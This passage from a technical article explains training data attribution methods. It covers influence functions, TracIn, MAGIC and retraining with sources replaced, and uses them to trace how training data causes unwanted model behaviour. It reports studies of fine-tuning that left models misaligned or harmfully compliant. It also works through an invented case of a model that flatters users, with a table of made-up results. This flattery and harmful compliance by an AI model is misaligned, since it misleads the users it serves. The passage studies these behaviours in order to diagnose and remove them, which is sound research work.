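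where θ stands for the model's parameters and L for the loss. The negative gradient of L is the push that training on z gives to the parameters. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the total training loss curves in each direction, and so how strongly the rest of the data resists the push. The gradient of f turns the resulting movement into a change in behaviour.

A model with two parameters shows why H matters. Suppose the behaviour is equally sensitive to both parameters, example A pushes the first by 2, and example B pushes the second by 1. Without H, A scores 2 and B scores 1. If H has a curvature of 10 for the first parameter and 0.5 for the second, including it changes A's score to 0.2 and B's to 2, which reverses the ranking.

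Nobody can invert the full Hessian of a model with billions of parameters, so Grosse and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats each layer separately and builds its part of the Hessian from two much smaller matrices. They also added a constant, called damping, to the curvature so that nearly flat directions would not produce enormous scores. This made the calculation possible for models with up to 52 billion parameters.

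Simpler methods leave out H and compare the gradients directly. TracIn, which *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) adapts to reinforcement learning, sums the comparison over checkpoints saved during training:

$$\text{TracIn}(z) = \sum_\tau \eta_\tau \, \nabla L(z,\theta_\tau)^\top \nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\theta_\tau)$$

Here η is the learning rate at checkpoint τ, and z_test is an example of the behaviour. Some methods also compress the gradients with random projections.

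### How well influence scores predict retraining

The influence formula assumes training has reached a single best set of parameters, but developers don't train language models that way. Grosse and colleagues acknowledged that influence functions are often a poor match for the results of real retraining. To measure the match, researchers remove random subsets of the data, retrain the model each time, and calculate the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) defines this correlation as the linear datamodeling score.

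The most accurate method by this measure avoids the Hessian and traces the effect of each example through every step of training. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) used it in *MAGIC* to predict the effect of removing random 1% subsets from instruction data for Gemma-2B. The predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the actual results, while older methods did no better than guessing. But each behaviour needs its own calculation, which takes about as much compute as a training run. Chen and colleagues reduce the compute by combining questions, though their largest language model had only 92 million parameters.

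Rougher scores can still help find the examples that matter most. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on wrong career advice, which made it misaligned in about 45% of test answers. They then tried different ways of choosing a fifth of the data to remove, and retrained the model 12 times for each. Removing random examples changed little. Removing the most influential fifth lowered misalignment to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%.

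The influence scores also reflected differences that a safety filter did not detect. Removing the fifth of the examples that WildGuard, a classifier for harmful text, rated most harmful made no significant difference. Paulo and colleagues could only partly explain why some examples had more influence. The more influential examples tended to be more overconfident and more clearly wrong, but selecting examples by such features worked less well than selecting them by influence score.

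The most influential examples may not be the whole cause of a behaviour. Removing them reduced misalignment by only five points because the remaining examples were enough to produce most of it, and training on a random 5% of the dataset matched the full effect. The influence scores also transferred poorly between models. Correlations between different models' scores ranged from about 0.6 to below zero, compared with 0.75 to 0.85 between runs of the same model.

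Different methods can also give high scores to different examples. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven models and found little agreement between those based on gradients, activations, text embeddings and shared words. *f-INE* (2025) reports that reshuffling the training data was enough to make the scores of several common methods inconsistent. A high score is therefore a reason to test an example by retraining, but it doesn't prove that the example caused the behaviour.

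### Retraining without a source or with a replacement

Removing a source and retraining directly tests its effect. The OLMo 2 preference data contained answers from 20 language models, some of which supplied far more than their share of the suspect pairs. Xiao and Aranguri removed all the data from the four most over-represented models. Harmful compliance fell to 2.3%, or to 1.2% when they used a variant of the activation method to identify the models. The retrained model's score on a mathematics test did not fall.

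Removing a source also makes the dataset smaller and can change its mix of subjects. If one teacher wrote all the medical answers, removing that teacher's data also removes all the medical examples. A fairer test replaces the source with a matched clean one. Another teacher can answer the same prompts at a similar length, or another group of raters can label the same comparisons. This test compares two sources, so it will miss a fault they share. Clarke and colleagues found that clean examples can also strengthen the effect of similar bad ones, so the replacement may change the effect of the remaining sources.

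Retraining twice on the same data usually gives different models, because the random starting values and the order of the examples vary. If f is the behaviour after training on a given dataset and f̂ is a prediction of it, Ilyas and Engstrom divide the expected error into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat f - f)^2\right] = \left(\hat f - \mathbb{E}[f]\right)^2 + \text{Var}(f)$$

A better method can reduce the first part but not the second, which comes from chance in training. A developer can remove this variation by fixing the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. That shows what the data did to one model, but a developer about to train a new one needs to know what the data do on average. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) recommend predicting the whole range of outcomes, since some examples change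 the spread without changing the average.

### A worked investigation

Suppose a tuned model flatters users in 30% of test cases, up from 12% before tuning. A teacher model wrote the SFT answers, and two annotation teams, A and B, each labelled half of the comparisons for preference training. A quarter of the teacher's answers open with praise. Team A chose the more flattering answer in 62% of its comparisons and team B in 51%. The checkpoint after SFT flatters users in 16% of cases, so most of the increase came during preference training, and team A's labels look like the main cause.

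The developer then retrains the model with matched replacements, using the same five random seeds for each condition. The invented results are:

| Source replaced | Average flattery rate (%) | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | – |
| Teacher | 19 | 11 |
| Team A | 18 | 12 |
| Team B | 29 | 1 |
| Teacher and team A | 15 | 15 |
| All three | 14 | 16 |

The teacher matters almost as much as team A. Replacing both lowers the rate by 15 points, rather than the 23 expected if their effects were independent. The 8-point difference is an interaction, an effect that appears only when both sources are present. The teacher's answers make the model praise users more often, which gives preference training on team A's labels more praise to reinforce.

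The teacher's contribution therefore depends on whether team A's labels are still in the data. Replacing the teacher lowers the rate by 11 points if the labels stay, but by only 3 if the developer has already replaced them. Replacing either source removes most of the problem, so the developer can choose the cheaper option. Influence scores for single examples would not show this, because they don't measure how examples act together.

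Sources can also hide each other's effects. Suppose instead that both teams favoured flattery, and that either team's labels alone would raise the rate to 28%. Replacing one team would lower the rate by just 2 points, so a developer who tested the teams only one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither was responsible.

The number of seeds determines which of these effects the developer can detect. Suppose the flattery rate varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 3 points, and that this variation is independent from run to run. The difference between two conditions with n runs each then has a standard error of

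$$3\sqrt{2/n}$$

With one run per condition, the standard error of the difference between two conditions is 4.2 points, so replacing team B could appear to lower the rate by 9 points or raise it by 7. With five runs per condition, the standard error is 1.9 points, and the falls of 11 and 12 points are clear. The interaction is also clear, although its standard error is 2.7 points because it combines four conditions. The 1-point fall for team B could still be chance. Confirming an effect that small at two standard errors would take about 72 runs per condition.

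The six conditions already require 30 training runs. The developer could save money by testing a smaller model first, but influence scores transfer poorly between models, which is a reason to repeat the most important comparisons at full size.

### Records that make tracing possible

None of these retraining runs is possible if the developer can't tell which examples came from which source. Each example therefore needs a record of its history:

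| Record | What it allows a developer to do |
|---|---|
| Teacher model and exact version | Remove or replace one teacher's answers, and check whether it shares a base model with the student |
| Full prompt, including any system prompt | Generate a matched replacement, or find an instruction that caused the behaviour |
| Annotator identifier and firm | Compare individuals and teams |
| Instructions in force at the time | Tell a careless annotator from one who followed a bad rule |
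| Edits, with the earlier text | See whether the writer or a later editor introduced a fault |
| Filters, with the rejected examples | Check whether selection created a pattern that the original data lacked |

The annotator identifier can be a code instead of a name, as long as it stays the same across projects and accompanies each individual rating. Generated answers need a version number even when they come from the developer's own models, since the goblin metaphors probably passed from one model to the next through such answers.

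Records can also be wrong. If contractors have passed off a chatbot's answers as their own, a run that replaces the "human" data will also replace some chatbot text. Outsiders usually have no records at all. Xiao and Aranguri chose OLMo because they knew of no other recent, competitive open model whose developers had released both the post-training data and the intermediate checkpoints.
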